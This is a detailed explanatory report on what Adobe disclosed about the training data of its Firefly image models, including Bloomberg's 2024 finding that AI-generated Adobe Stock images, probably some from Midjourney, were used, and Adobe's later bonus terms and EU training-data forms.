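# Adobe Firefly's training data and the report that it included Midjourney images

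## What Adobe said about Firefly's training data before April 2024

Adobe Firefly is a family of generative AI models that make images, and now also video and other media, from written descriptions. Adobe, the American software company behind Photoshop, released a public beta in March 2023. The commercial version followed on 13 September 2023, when Adobe (2023) described its output as "designed to be safe for commercial use". Adobe based this description on the claim that it had trained Firefly on pictures that were licensed or out of copyright, while competitors had gathered theirs from across the web without permission. In April 2024, Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that some of the licensed pictures had been made with AI generators, including Midjourney. Whether Adobe had misled anyone depends a good deal on what it had told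 people by then and how it had worded it.

Firefly is also the name of an app that now offers other companies' models alongside Adobe's own. In November 2026 these included models from OpenAI, Google, ByteDance, Kling and ElevenLabs, according to Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model*. Adobe's statements about training data apply only to the models it builds itself. An Adobe spokesperson made the same distinction in Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'*.

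### Why the source of the pictures mattered

An image generator learns from pictures paired with text. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, described the process to US senators in *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (2023). The developer feeds the model hundreds of millions of labelled images. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine what it draws for a given prompt, until its pictures fit the words. A user can then type "cat driving a 1950s sports car through the desert" and get a new picture, made from the weights rather than pasted together from stored photographs. The training set still shapes what the model draws. Rao said at the hearing that the first time Adobe's team typed "lawyer", the model returned only white men, according to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

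Many people began using image generators in 2022, and artists soon asked whose pictures had been used to train them. At the same hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, said the company started with a dataset of 5 billion online images and filtered it down to 2 billion for training. Stability had no arrangement to pay the images' owners. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist on several Marvel films, testified that AI companies had taken almost all of Ortiz's work without consent, credit or payment, and that people had used Ortiz's name as a prompt thousands of times.

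Artists sued, and two legal questions were open. One was whether a generated picture could infringe the copyright in a training picture. The other was whether copying pictures to train a model counts as fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told the senators that training is usually fair use, as long as the outputs don't resemble the inputs. Rao expected the courts or Congress to decide.

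The uncertainty was itself a problem for companies that wanted pictures for advertising campaigns, and Adobe built its pitch around it. At launch, Bloomberg's *Adobe Unveils New Image-Generating AI Tools Designed Not to Plagiarize Material* presented Firefly as a tool for professionals who worried about plagiarism. That year, Adobe's strategy chief, Scott Belsky, contrasted Firefly with models built on "openly scraped" data, according to The Star's *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024), a reprint of Bloomberg's April 2024 report.

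### Adobe Stock and its AI-generated images

Most of the licensed pictures came from Adobe Stock, Adobe's marketplace for ready-made images and video, where customers pay to license work uploaded by photographers, illustrators and other contributors, who receive royalties. On 5 December 2022, more than three months before the Firefly beta, Adobe told contributors that it had begun accepting illustrations made with generative AI (Hayward, *Announcing the Adobe Stock policy on generative AI content*, 2022). PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Will Now Let Contributors Sell AI-Generated Artwork* (2022) gave DALL-E and Stable Diffusion as examples of the tools, and reported that contributors would earn royalties on these images as on any others and that customers would get them on the same licence terms.

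Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ* requires contributors of AI-generated images to warrant that they hold the necessary rights, and it bars them from writing prompts around the names of artists whose work is still in copyright. Adobe leaves it to contributors to check whether the generator's terms permit a sale.

Adobe required contributors to label AI-generated images from early on, but the label carried little information. At first, contributors had to put "generative AI" in the title or keywords and tick a box reading "Created using generative AI tools". On 14 June 2023, once buyers had a search filter for AI images, Adobe dropped the title and keyword rule but kept the box. Hayward (2023) announced the change in *Update to metadata requirements for generative AI content*. Adobe has never required contributors to name the tool they used. The Star noted this in 2024, and Adobe's *Generative AI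 content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, still require only that box and a second one for fictional people and property. Adobe also does not discourage images from its competitors' generators. Its *Submit generative AI content* lists Midjourney and DALL-E alongside Firefly as examples of tools a contributor might have used.

Adobe can count the AI-generated images in its library by the boxes contributors tick, but the boxes don't show which ones came from Midjourney. The count also relies on contributors being honest. In April 2023 a user started a forum thread, *I thought AI generated stock was supposed to be declared?* (2023), to complain that a page of pictures looked like Midjourney's work but didn't mention AI in the descriptions. One person's impression is weak evidence of how common the practice was. The labelled images alone numbered about 57 million by April 2024, or 14% of the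 library, according to The Star.

On 11 June 2023, ten months before Bloomberg's report, a participant in the thread under Hayward's 2022 announcement pointed out that Firefly was trained largely on Adobe Stock. They urged Adobe to stop accepting AI images, or at least to keep them out of Firefly's training data, because the generators that made them had been trained on copyrighted work.

### The launch message and the Senate answers

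Adobe emailed its first statement to contributors on launch day, 21 March 2023. A forum post in *Announcing Adobe Firefly* (Hayward, 2023) preserves the text. The email listed the training data of "the first model of Firefly" as "Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content, and public domain content, where copyright has expired". Adobe uses "openly licensed content" to mean images that the rights holders have licensed without restriction. The first model was the beta, whose images nobody could yet use commercially. Adobe also promised contributors a compensation scheme, with details to come when the beta ended.

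The phrase "Adobe Stock images" was already broad enough to include AI-generated ones, and the readers of this email were best placed to notice, since some of them had uploaded such images. Adobe did not mention AI-generated images in the email or in any of its statements to senators, customers and policymakers over the next year. Its staff did discuss them in Discord posts, which had a much smaller audience.

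Adobe (2023) listed the same three data types in a press release that day. It added that the "professional-grade, licensed images" in Adobe Stock would help keep Firefly from generating content based on other people's intellectual property. It also said that later models would use training data "from Adobe and others".

In July Rao testified at a hearing on AI and copyright held by the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property. In the written testimony Rao stated that Adobe had trained the first model "only on licensed images from our own Adobe Stock photography collection", and that it might add openly licensed and public-domain images later if accuracy or bias required it. In the sworn opening statement Rao again said "only", but listed Adobe Stock, openly licensed and public-domain images as the training data. When Senator Chris Coons asked about the choice of data, Rao said Adobe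 Stock was "the only dataset used" in the version of Firefly on the web.

After the hearing, Senator Thom Tillis sent written questions to Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel. Rao's answers, in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, again contain both accounts. Two answers list all three data types for the first version of Firefly, and two others list only Adobe Stock. The difference may not matter much for copyright, since Adobe regarded all three types as safe to use, but it makes the word "only" hard to rely on, even in considered replies to a Senate committee.

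"Photography collection" is also a loose description. Adobe Stock includes illustrations, and in the summer of 2023 Adobe required contributors to file AI-generated images as illustrations. A senator who pictured a library of photographs would have had no reason to think of Midjourney. Rao may have been using the industry's usual term for such a business.

Tillis also asked how many copies of people's works a developer makes during training, and when. Rao replied in one sentence that Adobe had used "licensed data, and not any unauthorized data" for its first model. This is the broadest of Adobe's statements and the hardest to test against an AI-generated stock image, because the uploader has given permission but the artists whose work trained the image generator may not have.

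### Rao's proposal on disclosure

One of Tillis's questions was whether an AI company should have to keep and publish records of everything its model takes in. Rao answered that Adobe already shared the types of datasets behind its commercial models, and that anything more detailed could be very hard in practice, because developers build on commercial or open-source models whose data they don't fully know. Some datasets are also mixtures of other datasets, and some models keep learning from their users, so the full list keeps changing. Rao therefore suggested limiting any legal duty to "references to named datasets (if any)" or an accurate description of the types of data, such as user data, data under a particular licence agreement, copyrighted data and data in the public domain.

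The practical difficulties are real, but they apply less to Adobe than to most developers because Adobe ran the marketplace its pictures came from. The examples are more telling because, apart from user data, they classify material by legal status, and none refers to how an image was made. Under such a rule, "Adobe Stock" would be a complete answer whether none or half of the training images were AI-generated. Stability AI, which had not asked anyone's permission, was more open in this one respect. Brooks told the Senate Judiciary Committee that anyone could search its source dataset for a particular image or name. Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music Group, presenting the artists' side, told the senators that it is hard to opt out if you don't know what has been opted in.

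Rao was more willing to disclose information about Firefly's output. Asked whether companies should explicitly disclose the use of AI, Rao said yes and pointed to Content Credentials, a tamper-evident label that Adobe attaches to every picture Firefly makes.

### "Commercially safe" and the indemnity

On the day of the commercial release, Adobe published *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2023) for its business customers. Adobe explained there that "designed to be commercially safe" meant it was "taking a thoughtful approach" to developing the models, including where the training content came from. As an example, it gave the three data types from March, again for "the first model of Adobe Firefly". It added that some customers would be able to buy legal protection, but the answer did not guarantee that Firefly images would infringe no one's rights.

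The example could describe either the beta, which "the first model" had meant in March, or the commercial version, which these customers were about to pay for. The press release for the commercial version uses the same wording, again naming the three types for Adobe's "first model". Adobe has since clarified its position in an FAQ for contributors, updated in September 2026, which applies the same description to "the first commercially released Firefly model".

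The legal protection was an indemnity, a promise to defend customers sued over a Firefly picture and pay the damages. Rao had told Tillis that Adobe was indemnifying its enterprise users, but the FAQ limited this to customers who bought the right entitlement under a new contract. The indemnity covered claims that a Firefly output directly infringed someone's patent, copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights, up to the liability cap in the customer's existing contract.

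The exclusions narrowed the indemnity considerably. Adobe would not pay to the extent that a claim arose from the customer's changes to the picture, from other material combined with it, or from the context in which it appeared. The exclusion for changes covered even those made in Adobe's own Creative Cloud programs, although Rao had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that professionals start a piece with one click in Firefly "and then they finish it in the tool".

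The indemnity did not depend on what Firefly was trained on, so a covered customer would have had the same protection whether the training set contained no AI-generated images or millions of them. It was useful to a nervous legal department, but it was not evidence of what the training data contained.

### The Partnership on AI case study

Adobe repeated its account in March 2024 in a case study for the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil-society groups together to write guidelines for AI. Adobe hoped policymakers would find the document instructive. It described the difficulty of building a useful tool on "a curated dataset" and named the same three data types for "Adobe's first model", though the commercial version had been on sale for half a year. Adobe also claimed that curated, diverse data gives a model an advantage in producing "commercially safe and ethical results".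 Rao had used the same sentence in a March 2023 blog post, which The Star quotes.

Nearly all the disclosure in the case study *How Adobe designed its Firefly generative AI model with transparency and disclosure* concerns finished images. Adobe explained at length how each Firefly image carries a Content Credential recording that AI made it, and which model and version did so. Adobe gave policymakers one sentence on the sources of the training images.

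## Bloomberg's report and Adobe's response

Adobe's staff had been more forthcoming on Discord, a group-chat service where the company ran one forum for Adobe Stock contributors and another for Firefly. Bloomberg's article of 12 April 2024 was based mainly on messages from those forums. Several Adobe employees also talked to Bloomberg anonymously, and a company spokesperson gave a figure and a defence. The Discord posts are much better evidence than the anonymous accounts, and the spokesperson's figure is harder to interpret than it looks.

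### What Adobe's staff wrote on Discord

In September 2023 Michelle Haarhoff, an Adobe representative, told contributors that AI-generated images from Adobe Stock were "a small part of the Firefly training dataset", according to the reprint in The Star. Mat Hayward, who works with the contributors, wrote that "we decided to include this content for the commercially released version of Firefly" because the images improved the training data. Hayward also told contributors that people who had uploaded AI images were among those receiving the bonus Adobe paid when it released that version.

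So Adobe knew the training set contained AI-generated images and had included them on purpose. Hayward dealt with contributors rather than building models, and the post probably relayed what colleagues had said. But Hayward was writing for Adobe, to people with money at stake, and the spokesperson later confirmed the substance of the post by giving a figure for the AI-generated images.

Hayward was less explicit in public. In *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training*, posted on Adobe's open forum on 13 September, Hayward (2023) wrote that the bonus went to eligible contributors "with photos, vectors or illustrations". This wording covered AI-generated images because Adobe required contributors to file them as illustrations, but only readers who knew that rule would have noticed.

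The anonymous employees told Bloomberg that Adobe staff had disagreed since Firefly's early days about whether using AI-generated images was ethical and how it would look. Some had suggested gradually phasing such images out of the training data, but one of the employees said Adobe had no current plans to do so. Outsiders can't verify this account, and people who leak an internal dispute often favor one side. The account is consistent, though, with a change of plan that appears in the Discord posts.

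None of the posts that Bloomberg quoted names Midjourney. The most direct link is Brian Penny, a writer who had submitted thousands of AI-generated images to Adobe Stock, most of them made with Midjourney. Penny received the bonus, was surprised to qualify, and thought Adobe was wrong to train on such work. The payment doesn't prove that Adobe used any particular image. But Midjourney was popular among contributors, and no one has described Adobe filtering images by the tool that made them, so the training set very probably included some Midjourney images.

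### Whether the beta contained AI images

Hayward's phrase "decided to include" could mean that Adobe kept AI images out of the beta and added them for the commercial version, or that the beta already had them and Adobe decided not to remove them. The difference matters because Dana Rao's answers to the Senate in July 2023 concerned the beta. If the beta had no AI images, Rao left nothing out on this point.

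Posts by Raúl Cerón, who also works with the Adobe Stock community, support the second meaning. In March 2023, the month the beta opened, Cerón wrote that Adobe wasn't planning to train the public version on generated images. In June, in a post quoted by The Star, Cerón repeated that after the beta there would be "a new training database for it, leaving Gen AI content out of it". This suggests that the old database did contain such content, though Cerón may only have wanted to reassure contributors who disliked the flood of AI images. The employees' account of an argument going back to Firefly's early days also supports the second meaning.

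The dates also make this possible. Adobe Stock had been taking in AI images since the summer of 2022 but enforced its submission rules for them only from December, according to Stock Performer's *Is AI Killing the Stock Industry?*, a May 2023 analysis by a company that tracks sales for stock photographers. Anything Adobe collected for the beta from those first months could have included AI images without reliable labels, which would have been hard to remove. There can't have been very many of them by later standards.

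The beta's training data therefore probably included some AI-generated images, and Rao's description of it was probably incomplete. The evidence is not conclusive, because it rests on the wording of one employee's post about a different version of the model. It's also unclear what Rao knew. None of Senator Tillis's 18 written questions asked about AI-generated training images, although the answer to the one about publishing records of everything a model takes in was an obvious place for Rao to mention them.

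If the beta's training data included no AI-generated images, Adobe's answers to the Senate were complete on this point. They were soon out of date, because two months after the hearing Adobe released a model trained partly on such images.

Cerón had told contributors on Discord that Adobe would leave AI-generated images out of the training data for the public version of Firefly, but Adobe kept them in.

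### The 5% figure

Adobe told Bloomberg that other companies' AI tools had generated about 5% of the images used to train Firefly. In April 2024, 14% of Adobe Stock carried the AI label, but the two figures don't establish that Adobe had filtered out nearly two-thirds of the AI images before training.

The Adobe Stock library was changing so fast that its AI share depends heavily on the month. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who tracks the numbers, counted 8.5 million AI images in May 2023, or 2.5% of the library, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). On 18 September 2023, five days after Firefly's commercial release, the Microstock Life Wrap, a newsletter for stock contributors, used Adobe's own search filter and found 16,260,431 AI images among 334,595,774. That is 4.9%, although the newsletter's title is *4.5% of Adobe Stock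 Catalog is Now AI*.

| Date | AI-generated images | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | 2.5% | Adobe Stock library | Kneschke, in PetaPixel |
| 18 September 2023 | 16.3 million | 4.9% | Adobe Stock library | The Microstock Life Wrap |
| April 2024 | 57 million | 14% | Adobe Stock library | The Star |
| Not stated | Not stated | About 5% | Images used to train Firefly | Adobe, in The Star |

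The September share is very close to Adobe's 5%, but this doesn't show that Adobe trained on the whole library, because it must have finished collecting images some time before it released the model. If it stopped in May, AI images were about twice as common in the training set as in the library. If the 5% describes a later version, which Adobe trained in early 2024, they were much less common. Adobe didn't specify the version, so nobody outside the company can tell which is right.

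The two percentages also have different denominators. The 14% is a share of everything on sale in Adobe Stock, while the 5% is a share of a training set that left out some of Adobe Stock and, according to Adobe, also included openly licensed and public-domain pictures. The 14% also covers labelled AI images from any generator, including Firefly itself, whose output Adobe lets contributors sell, while the 5% covers only images from other companies' tools.

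The library counts are also imperfect because they depend on contributors to label AI images. Adobe disputed the percentage in the 2025 PetaPixel article, apparently meaning Kneschke's finding that AI images made up almost half of the library, but its statement gave no alternative figure.

Adobe's 5% figure covers all AI-generated images, so it can't be used to work out how many came from Midjourney. For example, if Adobe had trained Firefly on 200 million images, 5% would be 10 million AI-generated images, more than the entire labelled supply in May 2023. The 200 million is an invented number, because Adobe hasn't published the real one. The training set would have held 2 million Midjourney images if Midjourney had made one in five of the AI-generated images, and 8 million if it had made four in five.

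The 5% is therefore not Midjourney's share, which nobody has published, though some coverage didn't clearly separate the two. Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* gives the figure right after a passage about Midjourney's pictures, as if it counted only those. Adobe may not know Midjourney's share, because it never asked contributors which tool they had used.

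The spokesperson also called the AI-generated images "a very small subset" of those submitted to Adobe Stock, although there were 57 million of them, or one in seven.

### Testing Adobe's moderation claim

Adobe responded that AI-generated images had passed the same checks as everything else. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that every submission went through a "rigorous moderation process" to keep out other people's intellectual property, trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and references to artists' names. Rao had told the Senate in 2023 that a content moderation team also did "extra filtering" on images before they joined the Firefly dataset. Outsiders can test only the check on submissions, because they can search Adobe Stock but not the training set.

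In 2023 the artist Kelly McKernan complained on Twitter that sellers were tagging AI-generated images in Adobe Stock with McKernan's name. Two months later another user posted searches for other artists' names that often returned hundreds of results, including 334 for Beeple, according to Creative Bloq's *Artists complain of AI 'copyright infringement' on Adobe Stock*. The illustrator Loish, who was also on the list, objected to stock images that mimicked artists without their consent. Adobe replied that it prohibited prompts for such images, moderated submissions and promptly removed violations.

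These searches found artists' names in listings that moderators had let through, though the spokesperson claimed in April 2024 that the moderation process kept such names out. The searches don't show that the uploader typed the artist's name into the generator, or that Adobe later trained Firefly on the picture.

A clearer failure came seven weeks after Bloomberg's article, when the estate of Ansel Adams, the American landscape photographer who died in 1984, posted a screenshot of an AI-generated image on sale for $79.99 with "Ansel Adams-Style Landscape Photography" in its title. Smithsonian magazine's *Ansel Adams Estate Condemns Adobe for Selling A.I.-Generated Images* reports that the estate said it had contacted Adobe privately several times since August 2023, a month before Firefly's commercial release. Adobe removed the images, which it said broke its policy, and blocked the contributor.

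Ansel Adams's estate complained about sellers using his name without authorisation and called prompts and training data "separate issues", according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Removes AI Images in the 'Style of Ansel Adams' After Complaint* (2024). The complaint is therefore not direct evidence about Firefly's training set. But the images should have been easy for Adobe's moderators to catch, because the title named one of the best-known photographers, the estate had already warned Adobe, and the moderators were supposed to be looking for artists' names. Amateur Photographer asked why they had approved the images.

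Adobe's system hadn't automatically flagged Adams's name, and that summer the company admitted that it hadn't dealt well enough with content the system missed, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024). Adobe added many artists' names to its flag list and planned a button for reporting listings.

In September 2024 the head of Adobe Stock described a larger overhaul. Adobe had tripled its moderation team and begun auditing the existing collection with new software, and had reclassified or removed more than 100,000 items as a result. It was also introducing machine-learning classifiers to detect artists' names, a task it called "difficult and often imperfect". The 100,000 items are a tiny part of a library of about 400 million, and Adobe didn't say how many of them named artists and how many broke other rules. All of them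 had been in the collection before the audit, so earlier checks had missed or misclassified them.

Better software won't fully solve these problems, because contributors don't have to submit their prompts and Adobe can't easily check those for artists' names. If someone asks a generator for a picture in a living artist's style and uploads it under a bland title, the moderator has only the picture to judge by.

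If a training set includes an imitation of an artist's work with the artist's name beside it, the model can learn to connect the two. Fortune (2023) reported that, just before the commercial release, Adobe had argued that Firefly wasn't particularly prone to imitating artists' styles because its training data was licensed. That argument depended on Adobe's moderators catching these imitations, either at submission or in the extra filtering that Rao described. They missed some at submission, and it is unknown how many the extra filtering caught.

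### Deliberate choice or weakened sales pitch

In a post on X quoted by Creative Bloq, Rachel Metz, who reported the story for Bloomberg, called the inclusion of AI images in Firefly's data "a deliberate choice", not an accident, by a company that was publicly setting itself apart from the makers of those AI tools. The evidence for this is good. Hayward used the word "decided", Cerón had earlier announced the opposite plan, and Creative Bloq pointed out that Adobe could have excluded the images because contributors had labelled them.

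Adobe's reasons for the choice are less clear. Hayward said that AI images made for better training data, but didn't explain how in the quoted post. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who works on copyright and advertising, suspected that cost was a factor. Tushnet told Bloomberg that Adobe wanted to look like the superior alternative, "but it also wants really cheap inputs". At the time, Adobe was offering to pay contributors for batches of new photographs of things like bananas and flags, whereas the AI images were already in its library.

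Tushnet was less worried than Metz about the consequences for customers, and thought that training on AI-generated images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, though it undermined the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors. The point about safety is plausible, since a customer's main risk is that a Firefly image looks too much like someone's protected work, and a modest share of AI images in the training set needn't raise that risk much. It may still raise it a little. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* notes that Midjourney sometimes produces almost exact copies of its own training pictures. If a contributor uploaded one of those and the moderators missed it, Adobe would have trained on a copy that the uploader had no right to license.

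Metz and Tushnet don't really contradict each other, because Metz was writing about Adobe's candour and Tushnet mostly about legal risk. Both thought the episode damaged Adobe's claim to be different. That claim had persuaded people such as Bradford Newman, a lawyer who leads the AI practice at Baker McKenzie in Palo Alto. In June 2023 he described Firefly to VentureBeat as trained on "a clean dataset" in something like "a closed ecosystem". The same article mentioned that Adobe Stock accepted images from other companies' generators, but nobody quoted in it connected this to Firefly's training data.

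Tushnet added that Adobe didn't have to disclose what it trained on as long as it wasn't misleading consumers. Most of Adobe's earlier statements were literally true. The launch email and the Senate answers were correct that Adobe used Adobe Stock images and that contributors had licensed them to Adobe, but they were incomplete if the beta was trained on AI images, as it probably was. Adobe's current FAQ is certainly incomplete about the first commercial model. It accurately lists the usual three data types but doesn't say that "Adobe Stock images" covers the AI-generated images that Hayward said Adobe had decided to include. The September 2023 press release and legal FAQ have the same omission if their "first model" means the version then going on sale. By March 2024, when Adobe offered policymakers its case study on transparency, it had known for at least six months that the commercial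 model's training data included AI-generated images.

The Decoder judged Adobe technically correct but not fully transparent, which seems about right. Four days after Bloomberg's article, Adobe (2024) published a post about generative AI and its stock marketplace that again described Firefly's training data as "licensed content, such as Adobe Stock", without mentioning that AI had made some of it.

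## What Adobe's payments and required disclosures show

In September 2024, five months after Bloomberg's report, Adobe mentioned AI-generated images when it discussed Firefly's training in the public terms of its Firefly Contributor bonus. Adobe has paid this bonus every September since 2023 to contributors whose Adobe Stock content it used or considered for training. EU law now also requires Adobe to publish a form about the training data of its new models. The bonus terms are better evidence about AI-generated stock images because no question on the EU form clearly covers them.

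### The bonus terms

Hayward explained that the size of the 2023 bonus depended on how many of a contributor's images had ever been approved and, more heavily, on how many licences for those images had sold in the year to 2 June 2023. The public terms didn't mention AI-generated images.

In its 2024 terms, Adobe promised to pay for "any Generative AI content" that contributors had uploaded between 3 June 2023 and 2 June 2024 and that it had used for training. The wording leaves open whether there was any such content, but Adobe is unlikely to have written the rule if there was none, since it had already trained one model on AI images. The terms are therefore good evidence that it kept training on them after the first commercial release. They don't show how many images it used or in which models. An upload within those dates also doesn't prove that Adobe used the picture, because it said in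 the same announcement that Firefly doesn't train on everything in Adobe Stock.

A year later, Adobe changed "used" to "considered". The 2025 bonus covered photos, videos, vectors, illustrations and "Generative AI content considered for training" between June 2024 and June 2025, according to Adobe's *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025). An Adobe blog post from the day before, quoted by a contributor in the thread under Hayward's 2023 announcement, instead referred to content "made available for training". For the payment of 17 September 2026, Adobe kept "considered" and covered the year ending 2 June 2026.

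The 2025 and 2026 terms show that AI-generated images stayed in the pool Adobe chose from, but not that Adobe chose any, since it can consider an image and reject it. Adobe more likely kept using them than stopped. The new wording also applies to photographs, which Adobe has surely not given up, and to video, and the same 2026 FAQ confirms that Adobe uses Adobe Stock video to train Firefly. Adobe may have changed the wording because it was easier to pay for a whole pool than to trace what went into each model. If it had stopped using AI-generated images, it would have had good reason to advertise the fact after Bloomberg's article.

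One answer in the 2026 FAQ still describes the bonus as a payment for content "used" in training. The answer refers to "the commercially released Firefly model", as if there were only one, so it probably dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about 2026.

Contributors can't learn much from the payments about how much Adobe used their images for training. One contributor with more than 25,000 AI images in Adobe Stock reported getting $1 in September 2024. The sum depends on licences as well as training, so a dollar could mean that Adobe used few of the images or that hardly anyone licensed them. Adobe doesn't let contributors opt out of training.

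### The growth of AI images in the library

While Adobe was changing the terms, the number of AI-generated images on Adobe Stock was growing quickly. Robert Kneschke counted 313 million in April 2025, against 342 million other images, according to PetaPixel. That is 48% of the library, up from 14% a year earlier. Adobe disputes the percentage.

According to the September 2023 count, the library held about 16 million AI images and 318 million others. Over the next 19 months it gained about 297 million AI images and 24 million others, so AI images made up more than nine-tenths of the net growth. The comparison is rough, because different people made the two counts and both depended on contributors' labels. In *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* ("AI images without labels"), a 2025 German-language forum thread, a contributor complained that countless AI pictures still appeared with the filter set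 to exclude them.

Adobe told Bloomberg that 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, but that figure predates most of this growth. If Adobe had since picked training images at random from the newly added ones, the great majority would have been AI-generated. To keep the share near 5%, it would have had to select against AI images or rely mainly on older pictures. It may well have done either, but the bonus terms don't show whether it did.

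Growth has probably slowed since. Kneschke wrote that Adobe Stock accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025, and that waiting times for new uploads sometimes exceeded two months. In May Adobe introduced upload limits based on a contributor's past acceptance rate and sales. Photographers also reported far more rejections, usually because Adobe already had similar pictures.

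### The two EU forms

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the rules and the required form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the EU market, so Adobe hasn't yet had to publish a summary for the versions of Firefly that Bloomberg wrote about.

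Adobe has published disclosures for two later models. Adobe (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, which the company released in the EU on 28 October 2025, and Adobe (2026) covers Firefly Video Model 2, released on 20 August 2026.

| Field | Image Model 5 (November 2025) | Video Model 2 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours |
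| Latest data | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| Public datasets | Yes: OpenImages v7 and others with permissive licences | "No", followed by "Other datasets subject to permissive licenses" |
| Free images from websites | Flickr named; March 2023 to May 2024 | Same description, but no site or dates |
| Data licensed commercially from rights holders | Yes, images and video | Yes, images and video |
| Other private datasets | Yes; no names or description | Yes; no names, short description |
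| Provider-made synthetic data | Images, from Image Model 5 and an internal model | Images and video, from Image Model 5, internal models and vendors' models |

"More than 1 billion" is the highest of the three ranges that the Commission offers for images, so the real number could be far larger. Even 1 billion is more than the 655 million images that Kneschke counted on Adobe Stock in April 2025. A good part of the training set therefore came from outside Adobe Stock, unless the library grew by half in the five months before Adobe stopped collecting data or Adobe counted several versions of the same picture.

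OpenImages v7, a public collection of annotated pictures released by Google, is one such source. The Commission requires developers to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given medium, even if public data is a small share of all the data they used. The listing therefore doesn't mean that Adobe relied heavily on OpenImages.

Adobe also took pictures from websites. It said it searched photo-hosting, educational and museum sites for limited amounts of material in the public domain or under CC0, a notice owners use to give up their rights. It said it did not use crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. For Image Model 5, it named Flickr as the most relevant site. This is very different from scraping billions of pictures without asking, but Adobe still had to trust whoever put the CC0 notice on each picture.

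Adobe's answers about public data for Video Model 2 are inconsistent. Adobe ticked "No" for public datasets, then described some in the next row. Elsewhere on the form, it mentioned publicly available images under permissive Creative Commons licences, which are standard licences that allow free reuse. The Commission defines a "dataset" as a pre-packaged collection, so those images wouldn't count if Adobe collected them one by one. If that explains the "No", the description in the next row would be text that Adobe copied from the earlier form and forgot to delete. The paragraph about searching websites is also identical to the one in the earlier form, so it's unclear whether Adobe took any pictures from Flickr for the video model.

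Adobe listed Image Model 5 as a source of its own synthetic training data, presumably because an earlier version made pictures for training the final one, though Adobe doesn't explain. In 2026 it added "vendor proprietary workflows and models", which supplied enhanced or modified content such as series of image edits. So other companies' AI tools helped make training data for Video Model 2, this time on Adobe's behalf. Adobe named neither the vendors nor the models. The Commission asks for a general description of what such models were trained on, if the developer knows it and rights holders may need it, but Adobe gave none.

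### Why the forms don't mention AI-generated stock images

Adobe didn't name Adobe Stock on either form, or mention AI-generated stock images. The likely reason is that the Commission didn't ask.

Adobe Stock almost certainly counts as data licensed commercially from rights holders or their representatives. The Commission asks only whether the developer has such agreements and what media they cover. It explains in its notice that it requires little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the agreements. That makes sense for a photographer who uploaded pictures to Adobe Stock, but less so for an artist whose work helped train Midjourney. That artist signed nothing with Adobe and can't learn from the form that Midjourney's pictures may have gone into Firefly.

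The section on synthetic data doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only data "created by or on behalf of the provider", meaning the model's developer. A contributor who makes a picture with Midjourney and uploads it for sale isn't working on Adobe's behalf, so Adobe could leave the picture out of that section and still follow the instructions. The notice does call for a comprehensive account of all training data, so AI-generated stock images arguably belong somewhere in it. Adobe could have mentioned them in the two optional comments on its training data, where it wrote "N/A" instead. But their absence isn't evidence that Adobe had stopped using them.

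The most relevant section of the form covers other private datasets, which a developer obtained from third parties without a commercial licence from the rights holders. If the datasets aren't publicly known, the Commission asks for a description of their content and gives synthetic data as one example of what to mention. Adobe left this row out of the Image Model 5 form. In 2026 it filled the row in, saying that the data came from "global creators and content providers" and showed people, products, environments, illustrations and graphics. It didn't say whether any of the data was AI-generated.

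### The forms and Adobe's marketing

Adobe's page about generative AI says the company trains Firefly only on licensed content, "such as Adobe Stock", and public-domain content whose copyright has expired. In 2023, Adobe also listed openly licensed content. The Image Model 5 form shows that Adobe still used openly licensed content, so the current statement is accurate only if "licensed" includes pictures that anyone may use for free. CC0 pictures don't fit neatly into either category, because their owners gave up the copyright before it expired.

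The bigger omission is Adobe's own synthetic data. Adobe declared it on both forms but left it out of the marketing sentence, even though that sentence uses the word "only". Pictures from Adobe's own models may pose little copyright risk, but a customer would not guess from that sentence that Firefly was trained on them. Adobe also writes on the same page that it doesn't "mine the web". That is defensible if mining means bulk collection, though some readers will be surprised that the form lists Flickr.

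In December 2025 the author Elizabeth Lyon filed a proposed class action alleging that Adobe had trained SlimLM, its small language models for working with documents, on a dataset containing pirated books. The allegations do not concern Firefly.

### How the AI Accountability Lab scored Adobe

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the EU forms. An evaluator works through 242 questions, skipping those that don't apply, and gives each answer 0, half a point or a full point. A second person checks the result. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, based on its importance. Points for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and points for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

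Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab applied the method to the Image Model 5 form on 22 July 2026. Its *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gave the form 71.79% for transparency, a C+, and 82.38% for usefulness, a B+. On private data, the form scored only 16.52% for transparency.

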